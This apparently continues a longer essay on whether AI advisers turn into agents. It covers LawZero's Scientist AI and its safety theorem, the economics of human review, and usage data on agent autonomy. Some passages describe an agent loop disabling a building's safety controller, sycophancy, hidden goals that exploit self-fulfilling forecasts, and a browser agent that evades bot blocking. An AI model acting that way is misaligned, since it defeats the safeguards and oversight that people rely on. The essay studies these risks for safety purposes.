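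Both arguments become alarming only if the program scores plans by the consequences of proposing them. If it scores them as if someone had carried them out in full, the change worth $168,000 comes first and the contract loses its advantage. "Connect the adviser to the building controls" might still top the list, but the manager would see it and could refuse. (Google's engineers arrived at much the same plan after operators complained about the work of implementing advice.) Hiding such a plan, or steering the manager towards it, improves the score only when the score depends on the manager's reaction.

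The discussion under the 2014 post settled on the modest claim that one can construct a toy case in which the tool's best plan is to become an agent. Determining how far this applies to real systems would take much longer research.

### How goals get into a language model

Developers don't write either scoring rule into a chatbot, but training can have much the same effect. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training can introduce goals through imitation and through reinforcement learning. They report no experiments to support this. They work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

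In the first stage of training, a network learns to continue text that people wrote. People write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, so the network learns how they pursue these aims as well as the facts they mention. If many consultants' reports end by recommending more consultancy, the network will learn to end reports the same way, producing sentences that serve the consultants' aim. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the AI company Anthropic found that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviours makes models more likely to reproduce them.

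Developers then reward the network for answers that human raters like. This amounts to scoring answers by their consequences, because the reward depends on a person's reaction. Suppose raters see two replies to the manager. One confidently recommends switching off the chiller, and the other adds that this might breach a contract. If six raters in ten prefer the confident reply, training pushes the model towards it whether or not there is a contract. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an example already visible in language models.

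Sycophancy is good evidence that rewarding a model for approval produces answers aimed at approval. It is weaker evidence that models will form the far-reaching plans that worried Armstrong, because a rater reacts to one answer within minutes, whereas the score of Armstrong's planner depends on what people do over months. Developers come closer to Armstrong's case when they reward a model for the final result of a long task.

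### How Scientist AI would avoid both

Scientist AI is an attempt to train a predictor without either source of goals. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this requires developers to change only the training objective and how they process the data.

In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The 2026 papers divide the work slightly differently. A predictor, whose model of the world is implicit in its network's weights, assigns all the probabilities, and an explainer proposes hypotheses for the predictor to evaluate. For example, if a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the predictor might assign it a probability of 0.05.

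The designers change the predictor's data to keep it from imitating people. A program treats direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed code as facts, and turns everything else into a record of which source said what, and when. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true and which the predictor can safely learn from. LawZero calls this step contextualisation.

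The predictor must then consider whether a claim is true as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Suppose it starts with a 30% probability that a company can do without its standby chiller. A firm that sells energy-saving contracts then writes that the chiller is unnecessary. Such a firm would write this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were not, so the probability rises only to

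(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

The same statement from an independent engineer who would make it wrongly only 10% of the time would raise the probability to 79%. A network trained to imitate text would instead learn how often people write that chillers are unnecessary.

The explainer is meant to supply considerations that a quick estimate misses. The predictor might first estimate a 90% chance that switching off the chiller does no harm. If the explainer then adds the possibility that an insurance contract forbids the shutdown, and the predictor gives that a 40% probability, the estimate falls to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 0% = 54%.

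Each query to Scientist AI has one correct answer, the Bayesian posterior P(y | x, D). This is the probability of statement y given the context x and the dataset D, starting from a prior that favours simpler causal theories. The training loss reaches zero only when the predictor gives exactly this probability for every query, so the training target leaves no choice of answer to preference. A chatbot, by contrast, can answer a question in thousands of acceptable ways, and rewards for approval help to choose among them. "Correct" here means faithful to the prior and the data, so Scientist AI's answer can still mislead if the data are poor.

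Training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, a condition that the designers call consequence invariance. This applies to developers as well as the algorithm. They may not compare several versions of the predictor in use and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best, since that version may have influenced the outcomes. They may add later events to a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own answers. During training it is given questions of the form "what would be the probability of Y if you answered q?" for various values of q. Fornasiere and colleagues take this idea from work on counterfactual oracles, and they regard making the predictor accurate on such questions as an open problem.

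*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes a toy example that shows how much a consequence-invariant predictor could still steer. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn, and forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. Any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker to a particular position without being inaccurate. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image positions alike. If its forecast favours a step right at −3, it must favour a step left by the same amount at 3, so the predictor cannot pull the marker towards +5 from every position. It can still pull the marker towards zero, because that pull is symmetrical. The paper does not work out how many targets the symmetries of the real world would rule out.

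### The safety theorem

LawZero released that paper on 2 July 2026, as a formal case that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

The case assumes a guardrail around the predictor. Before releasing an answer, ordinary software has the predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the user gets the answer and if the user gets none. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The software compares the risk of harm with and without the answer in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the risk without an answer were 1%, the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The software withholds the answer when the increase reaches a set threshold.

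The designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit A on how much extra risk they will accept over a whole period of use. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio's team then sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the correct answers. The theorem uses two numbers:

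- **R** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among randomly initialised networks.
- **C** is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band at any time.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R and training multiplies it by no more than C, so it ends at no more than C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed C × R either.

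If one random predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 100% and the theorem gives no protection. The protection therefore depends on the sizes of R and C. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the chance of a dangerous system "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. But the paper gives no estimate of either number for any real network, and notes that nobody can compute them directly in practice.

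### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The paper argues that R is small because one wrong answer rarely causes a catastrophe. A dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm repeatedly, in a coordinated pattern that keeps a harmful plan going. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If a guardrail predictor had a 1% chance of making each necessary error, and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

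The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A network uses the same weights for all its answers, so one learned habit, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 errors together. R would then depend on how rare the habit is. The paper describes the figure as illustrative, and its theorem does not assume independence. An appendix gives a more careful argument that if a predictor's errors point in a random direction among a very large number of possible ones, many of them are exponentially unlikely to fall on the few directions that matter for H. The appendix notes that such errors can be far less rare if the harmful ones happen to lie in directions where the network can vary with little effect on its loss.

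The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal about real-world effects, so nothing in it directly favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if it selected for a feature that happened to correlate with danger. The paper suggests checking whether such features predict a proxy for danger among predictors with similar loss. Researchers could also search a narrow band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Random sampling is least useful for studying good predictors, because almost every randomly initialised network predicts badly.

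A simpler result doesn't require a bound on C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the correct probabilities, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses those probabilities. That ideal guardrail must still keep the total risk below A. A thousand answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 could together raise them by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the designers would have to divide the total allowance among the answers.

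The theorem does not cover the risks from deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, agents built on top of the predictor, or honest mistakes. For example, if the data contain no evidence that insurers require standby chillers, even a perfectly honest predictor may predict that switching one off would be harmless.

### Objections that the paper answers

One objection is that a capable network might contain a goal-directed process that nobody trained for. Bengio's team replies that errors must form a coordinated pattern to bring about H, whatever causes them, and that such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss. This reply is only as strong as the estimate of R, and a hidden goal is a single cause that could coordinate many errors.

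Another difficulty is that a network's answers may not reveal everything it represents internally, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI's explainer has to put its reasons into sentences, and the predictor assigns each one a probability. Reasons that don't support the conclusion increase the loss. This covers only what the network can put into words, and the paper acknowledges that the problem is not fully solved. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that a weaker guarantee would be enough for safety: people can trust the system when it expresses high confidence, even though it may withhold knowledge.

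The predictor might also never learn what it means for an everyday statement to be true, as opposed to widely repeated, because most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims. The designers expect it to favor facts because one fact can explain many people's statements at once. For example, if compound C has property P, that fact accounts for what chemists in many laboratories wrote about it. In the paper, this is an assumption that researchers need to test in any working system.

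### Where the goals go

If all of this works, Scientist AI would supply the world model in Yudkowsky's list and part of the explanation. It would not need to understand the user's aim, because it only answers the question it receives. The manager could ask about each of the three known energy savings and compare the answers, and the only goals would be the manager's.

A plan that nobody has thought of is harder to get, because something has to search for candidates and rank them. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the component that generates ideas to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral predictor checks them. The search is then goal-directed, and the safety of the result depends on the check. A search through many candidates also tends to find the ones that the predictor overrates. If the search submits 10,000 useless plans and the predictor wrongly approves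 one in a thousand, ten useless plans will be approved.

The guardrail's designers also have to define harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves this to people, and says that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". The paper suggests that a rougher definition may be enough, because it affects only the guardrail and not the training.

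Good advice requires goals, but they can belong to the person who asks, or be written in code that people can read, instead of being in the network that makes the predictions. This supports Karnofsky's main point, that prediction can in principle be separated from preference. Yudkowsky was right that separating them takes difficult technical work, and that some part of an adviser powerful enough to invent plans has to optimise.

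### What exists so far, and what outsiders say

The 2026 safety paper describes no trained system and reports no measurements. It lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no algorithm. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero's *Research* page listed three works in November 2026. Two set out the proposal, and the third is an experiment which found that existing language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. None reports results from a trained Scientist AI.

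In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale, according to LawZero (2026). The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero first wants to build a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models.

The safety paper proposes a cheaper experiment. Researchers could take an ordinary language model, train it further on contextualised data with the new objective, and compare its honesty and reasoning with the original's. The theorem would not apply to the retrained model, because the original may already have learned to imitate human aims. But the comparison would show whether the new data and objective make a measurable difference.

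Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, is sympathetic to the project but thinks it still leaves room for hidden goals. When several forecasts would each come true once announced, LawZero's software has to pick one, for example by preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig thinks a capable system could learn to exploit that choice. He suggests reporting a range instead, which would remove the choice.

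Other critics doubt that the project will matter in practice. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, they think the approach would be less technically solid than it looks on paper, and that it may arrive too late because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Wiblin adds that the biggest practical objection used to be that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor can be made into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

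## How an adviser is turned into an agent, and how far this has gone

Even a perfectly honest predictor with no goals would be easy to build into an agent. A programmer only has to write a short loop around it:

```
goal = "cut the electricity bill"
history = []

repeat:
    action  = adviser("Which next action best serves the goal?", goal, history)
    result  = carry_out(action)
    history = history + [action, result]
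```

First, the adviser names the standby chiller and the program switches it off. An hour later, the building's safety controller switches the chiller back on. The program adds this to the history and asks the adviser again. An accurate answer to "Which next action best serves the goal?" may now be to disable the safety controller. Every answer was true and the adviser gains nothing from a lower bill, but the program as a whole is working around an obstacle, as an agent would.

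The adviser supplies only intelligence, one of the three pillars of agency. The `carry_out` line supplies affordances, which include anything the program has a password for. The `history` line supplies memory, and the first line supplies a goal that stays the same on every pass. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to treat each query as if it were the first, because an agent needs a lasting state to hold its goals and its picture of its own situation. But the loop keeps that state in an ordinary file outside the network. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of loop and note that a user could build one inadvertently. A company might start by pasting last month's results into this month's question to get better advice, and later let a script carry out the routine parts of that advice.

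A proof about the adviser therefore does not cover the whole system, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges. Whoever writes the loop may leave out the guardrail that the theorem assumes. Keeping it would help only against harms that somebody has defined, so a guardrail set to catch mass casualties, for example, would probably let the program disable the safety controller.

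The software around the predictor can also reintroduce problems that the predictor avoids, such as having to choose among several forecasts that would each come true once announced. Heitzig suggests that guardrails express the risk of harm as a range and compare its upper end with the limit. With a limit of 2% and a range of 0.5% to 4%, the software would withhold the answer or refer it to a person, whereas a single estimate of 1.5% would let the answer through.

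*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) explains why the simplest loops can also make poor agents. One way to turn a predictor into an agent is to ask it what a capable agent would do next, and then do that. But the predictor has learned from agents of varying skill, so it may choose each action as if somebody less competent would take the later ones. Suppose that rebuilding the cooling controls saves $20,000 a month if the later steps go well and costs $30,000 if they go badly, while raising the server room temperature reliably saves $8,000. If typical operators fail 40% of the time, rebuilding is worth 0.6 × 20,000 − 0.4 × 30,000 = $0, so the predictor chooses to raise the temperature. It does so even if the loop itself would fail only 5% of the time, which would make rebuilding worth $17,500.

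The remedy is to train the model further on its own output, as chatbot developers already do when they train with human feedback. This would break Scientist AI's rule against learning from the predictor's own deployed answers. An honest predictor run in a plain loop might therefore be a clumsier agent than a chatbot with the same knowledge, unless the builder had its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and retrained it anyway.

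### When users stop reading the advice

An adviser can also become an agent without anybody deciding that it should. This has long happened with ordinary scripts. A system administrator writes a script that lists old files for deletion, checks the list every morning for a month, finds no mistakes, and then lets the script delete the files.

A good record justifies less trust than it seems to. If the facilities manager has checked 50 recommendations and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%, since at that rate 50 correct recommendations in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The record is also weak evidence about rare, expensive mistakes, such as the one with the insurance contract. And once the manager stops checking new recommendations, the record stops growing.

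Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, more often let it act without approving each step. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Some of the experienced users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later learned how to set it up.

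The experienced users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Many had therefore moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong. This works well for a programmer who can restore yesterday's version of a file, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

Users can also write standing rules that let the agent run certain kinds of commands without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one, and that the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched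 off.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise, Claude Code no longer asks a person to approve each action. Instead, a second program checks the actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

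### What can block the conversion

A provider that wants its AI only to give advice can try to stop outsiders from building the loop that turns it into an agent. It could start with a guardrail that refuses certain queries, like the one planned for Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it protects.

Such a filter can catch a request for the next step in emptying someone's bank account. It is much worse at catching harmless-looking steps, because "Which of these changes would save the most?" is the same question whether the manager or a program asks it. Refusing to recommend actions at all would make the adviser useless to the manager and still not stop the loop. A program could take 50 candidate actions from a list or a weaker model, ask the adviser how likely each is to succeed, and carry out the one rated most likely. Google's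 PaLM-SayCan robot worked roughly like this in 2022. A language model scored each skill on a fixed list as a next step, a second model scored the robot's chance of completing it, and the robot performed the skill with the highest combined score.

The provider could also limit the number of queries. A program that asks about 50 candidates at each of 100 steps needs 5,000 queries, so a limit of 200 a day would stretch the task to 25 days. But the limit would also affect a firm with many analysts, and a loop that asks directly for the best action needs only 100 queries, which fits within one day's limit. Looking for the pattern of a loop across many queries would work better, but providers often cannot see it. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but has no reliable way to tell which requests from other companies' software belong together.

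Restricting the adviser to a chat window also offers limited protection, because other software can operate the window. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. The company behind another, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past systems designed to block bots. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that websites can verify their source.

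Withholding the weights makes the other measures harder to avoid, because outsiders then have to use the provider's servers, where the filter and the limits apply. It does not stop a loop that stays within those limits, and it fails if the weights leak or another company offers a comparable model on easier terms. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose among models from different companies, so a customer whom one company refuses can switch in minutes. However, almost all the agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so if those three companies all refused, most of these products would need another model.

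Contracts can forbid customers from automating the adviser's recommendations, but somebody has to notice the breach. Such contracts work best against established businesses, which can be traced and have money to lose, and poorly against anonymous users. In a similar dispute, Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site. Amazon could do this because it had found out what Comet was and who made it.

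None of these measures stops a provider from converting its own adviser into an agent. The provider can rewrite the filter, raise the limits, run the weights as it likes and change its terms of service. It could promise customers or investors to keep the system advisory, with penalties for breaking the promise, but they could release it from the promise if they came to want an agent too. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical measures alone cannot deal with either misuse or conversion, and also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

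### From scaffolds to personal agents

People outside the AI companies built many of the early loops. Programmers began connecting language models to other software soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free scaffold that gave GPT-4 a goal and ran it in a loop much like the one above. It attracted a great deal of interest but was not very useful, because it often repeated itself or lost track of the task.

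The companies that owned the models soon turned them into agents themselves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects some of their announcements. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to "the age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that could watch a person do a task once and learn to plan similar tasks.

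Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, 24 were released or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT and Perplexity both started in 2022 as services that answered questions. ChatGPT now answers simple questions and acts on websites in the same window, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise which requests will lead to real actions.

Each agent's autonomy was rated on a five-level scale based on the user's role. The user directs the work at level 1, mainly gives approval at level 4, and only watches at level 5.

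| Type of agent | Number | Usual level | When a person is involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1–3 | In Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, after each set of actions |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Often only at logins and payments |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1–2 in design, often 3–5 in use | Mainly while setting up the agent |

In at least six of the business products, an event such as a new email can start the agent, which then finishes the task without human involvement. Four of the 30 agents can act autonomously but have no documented way to be stopped. The Index included only systems that could already act, so it shows what agents were like in 2025 but not what share of all AI products they made up.

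By late 2026 the largest consumer companies were offering agents to the general public. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (2026) reports that it is free and can answer questions and help with purchases. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), but this figure doesn't show how many of them let Muse do more than answer questions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps, according to Bell's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026).

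OpenAI introduced its own personal agents, called Dots, three weeks after Muse. Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. Much like the loop at the start of this section, a Dot has a goal from the user, a memory that carries over between conversations, and thousands of ways to act. Both Muse and Dots can use a person's emails, logins and calendar, as Parvez (2026) noted in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

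OpenAI at first limited Dots to subscribers on expensive plans. On 2 December it extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that a wider release had depended on making the agents use less computing power. OpenAI says that its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model handles the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of the model that Dots launched with. So expense delayed the wider release, rather than any of the blocks described above.

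### How much freedom people give their agents

A product that can act alone doesn't always do so. Anthropic studied nearly a million actions that other companies' software agents had carried out using Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About half were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions from limited context. For instance, it could not always distinguish an agent trading real money from one taking part in a test.

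People had some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The agent partly made up for people's lower involvement by asking questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The agent's median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom as well as getting better ones. The length of these turns then fell slightly, while the number of users doubled.

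These figures come from one company and predate both Muse and Claude Code's new default, so they probably understate how much agents do alone now. A later Anthropic study found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked software developers how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of activity. The share who gave agents high autonomy ranged from 34% for planning to 53% for testing. The answers varied much more between developers than between activities, so a rule that agents may only advise on planning would change little for some developers and a great deal for others.

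Outside programming, people say they want to stay in control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. In their written answers, they tended to prefer an AI that did much of the task but left oversight, approval or the final decision to a person. Those who trusted the AI more, or had already used AI for the task, wanted more automation. If the same is true of individuals over time, people will want more automation as they get used to agents, much as the habits of Claude Code's users changed.

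### Was Karnofsky's forecast right?

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outdo tools and be worth more money. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's forecast, asked who had been right. One participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the generative AI boom, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

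From 2020 to about 2023, the forecast looked good. The most general AI systems only produced text. They could draw up a plan, explain it and discuss alternatives, and then they stopped, as Karnofsky had said a tool would. Anyone who had expected such broad ability to appear first in a system pursuing its own goals had reason to be surprised.

The forecast is wrong as a description of what companies sell and promote in late 2026. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all offer agents, and in Claude Code even the default setting has changed from asking to acting. Many people still use AI only for advice, and a person still has some part in most of the actions that Anthropic measured. But advice is now one function of a general-purpose product, which will often carry out its own advice if the user agrees.

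Karnofsky's technical point, that developers could leave out the execution step, has proved more accurate. But the step is easy to add as well as to leave out, and whether developers would add it depended on what they and their customers wanted.

A defender could reply that the forecast was about AGI, which has not arrived. But for the forecast to come true now, companies would have to remove the execution step they only recently added to their products.

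## The cost of keeping a person between advice and action

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that companies will turn advisory AIs into agents because customers want results, and advice is only a substitute for them. People who ask Google Maps for a route want to be at their destination, and people who ask which stock to buy want the profit. Once an AI can deliver the result itself, the person who reads and carries out its advice becomes an expense. Gwern concluded that buyers would systematically prefer agents unless they were considerably worse.

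### A fast adviser and a slow reader

Gwern's main tool is Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does. If that part takes up a share f of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose an AI takes 1 minute to prepare a recommendation, and a person takes 9 minutes to read it, decide and act. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 9.1 minutes instead of 10, a speed-up of about 1.1 times. Removing the person cuts the job to 1 minute, a tenfold speed-up, even if the AI gets no faster.

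| AI's time | Total with the person | Total without | Gain from removing the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 times |
| 6 seconds | 9.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 91 times |

The person still takes 9 minutes however fast the AI becomes, so keeping them in the process sacrifices more and more speed as the AI improves. Gwern adds that at some point it may be worth replacing the person with an AI that does the job worse, if that AI is fast or cheap enough.

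High-frequency trading is the extreme case, because firms compete over tiny fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each trade, improving the algorithm could at most double the trading speed. So the firms let the software trade alone, and they sometimes lose money as a result. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern found this unsurprising, since no profitable firm could afford enough people in the loop to work out what was wrong before the losses mounted.

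Most work is less hurried than this. The facilities manager chooses an energy saving once a month, and at $60 an hour the 9 minutes cost $9. But Google's cooling controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. At 9 minutes each, reviewing them would take 43 hours a day, more than five people's full-time work. Grace argued similarly in *Superintelligence 15* that checking in with an AI once a day would be little trouble, but things could get very slow if a person had to understand every decision about how the AI allocates its internal resources.

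Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured the cost of review on 220 professional tasks, which took experts an average of 404 minutes each. Other experts needed 109 minutes to assess an AI's version. If nobody checked the work, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts. But the graders preferred its version only 39% of the time. If a person reviews one attempt and does the task by hand whenever the AI's version falls short, the average time is

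4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

Having the AI try once and an expert repair the result is only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything. Letting the AI try repeatedly raises the figure to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, a single try followed by repair was slower than not using AI.

Newer models do better work, so these ratios are out of date, but the limit set by review time is harder to overcome. Even if an AI produced perfect work instantly, 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to 3.7 times.

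### When a review pays for itself

Amdahl's law counts the reviewer's time but not the mistakes that the reviewer prevents. A simple rule puts a price on those:

worth of a review = error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

If an AI makes a mistake in 1% of its actions, a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and each mistake costs $200, then each review saves $1 on average. A company that pays $5 for each review will drop the reviews. If a mistake costs $10,000, each review saves $50, and the company will keep them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for deciding which uncertain readings of invoices and bank statements to send to a person.

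The next table applies the rule to four decisions, with invented figures.

| Decision | Error rate | Share caught | Loss per error | Worth of a review | Cost of a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund on a small order | 1% | 50% | $200 | $1 | $5 |
| Payment to a supplier | 1% | 50% | $10,000 | $50 | $5 |
| Five-minute cooling adjustment | 1% | 10% | $50 | $0.05 | $9 |
| Switching off a standby chiller | 10% | 80% | $50,000 | $4,000 | $9 |

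The company would keep a person for the supplier payment and the chiller. In general, it would keep one where mistakes are expensive or hard to undo and the AI still makes a fair number of them. A person who knows something the AI doesn't, as the manager does about the insurance contract, also catches a larger share of the errors. And the check has to be quick. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first widely used AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. They expect the cost of checking to fall much more slowly than the cost of automation, making it rational for more companies to skip the check, especially when other people bear part of the loss.

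The case for review also weakens as the AI makes fewer mistakes. With a 1% error rate, the $5 review breaks even when a mistake costs $1,000. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the break-even point rises to $10,000, and the supplier payment becomes a borderline case.

Reviewers also stop actions that were fine. Lonkar recommends counting how often reviewers change correct output as well as how often they catch mistakes. Suppose the reviewer of small refunds wrongly blocks 2% of the correct ones, and each wrong block costs $50 in annoyed customers. That comes to about $1 per action, which cancels the review's entire benefit.

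The rule treats each mistake separately, although an agent's later actions often build on its earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for mistakes that spread. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength of the spread, the average cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

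If mistakes don't spread, β is zero and the company should review either everything or nothing. If they do spread, and the expected harm h is below the review cost c, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / (2βh), or all of them if that exceeds 100%. With a $5 review, $2 of expected harm and β = 1, the company should leave 75% of actions unreviewed. The formula leaves out any harm from reviewed actions, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of review.

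The company still has to decide which quarter to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people any that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, or in which the system has low confidence. The cost of review depends on how well the system picks these out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At $5 a review, the difference is $480 per thousand tasks.

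Dropping the review can take up more of people's time than it saves. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that must later repair the AI errors it fails to catch. Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour to handle by hand. With AI, someone spends 15 minutes checking a draft, but one draft in ten contains an error that the check misses and that takes five hours to fix. The average is 15 + 0.1 × 300 = 45 minutes, a quarter less than by hand. If nobody checks the drafts and three in ten contain such an error, the average is 0.3 × 300 = 90 minutes. In Amdahl's example, removing the person gives a tenfold gain only if no errors need fixing later.

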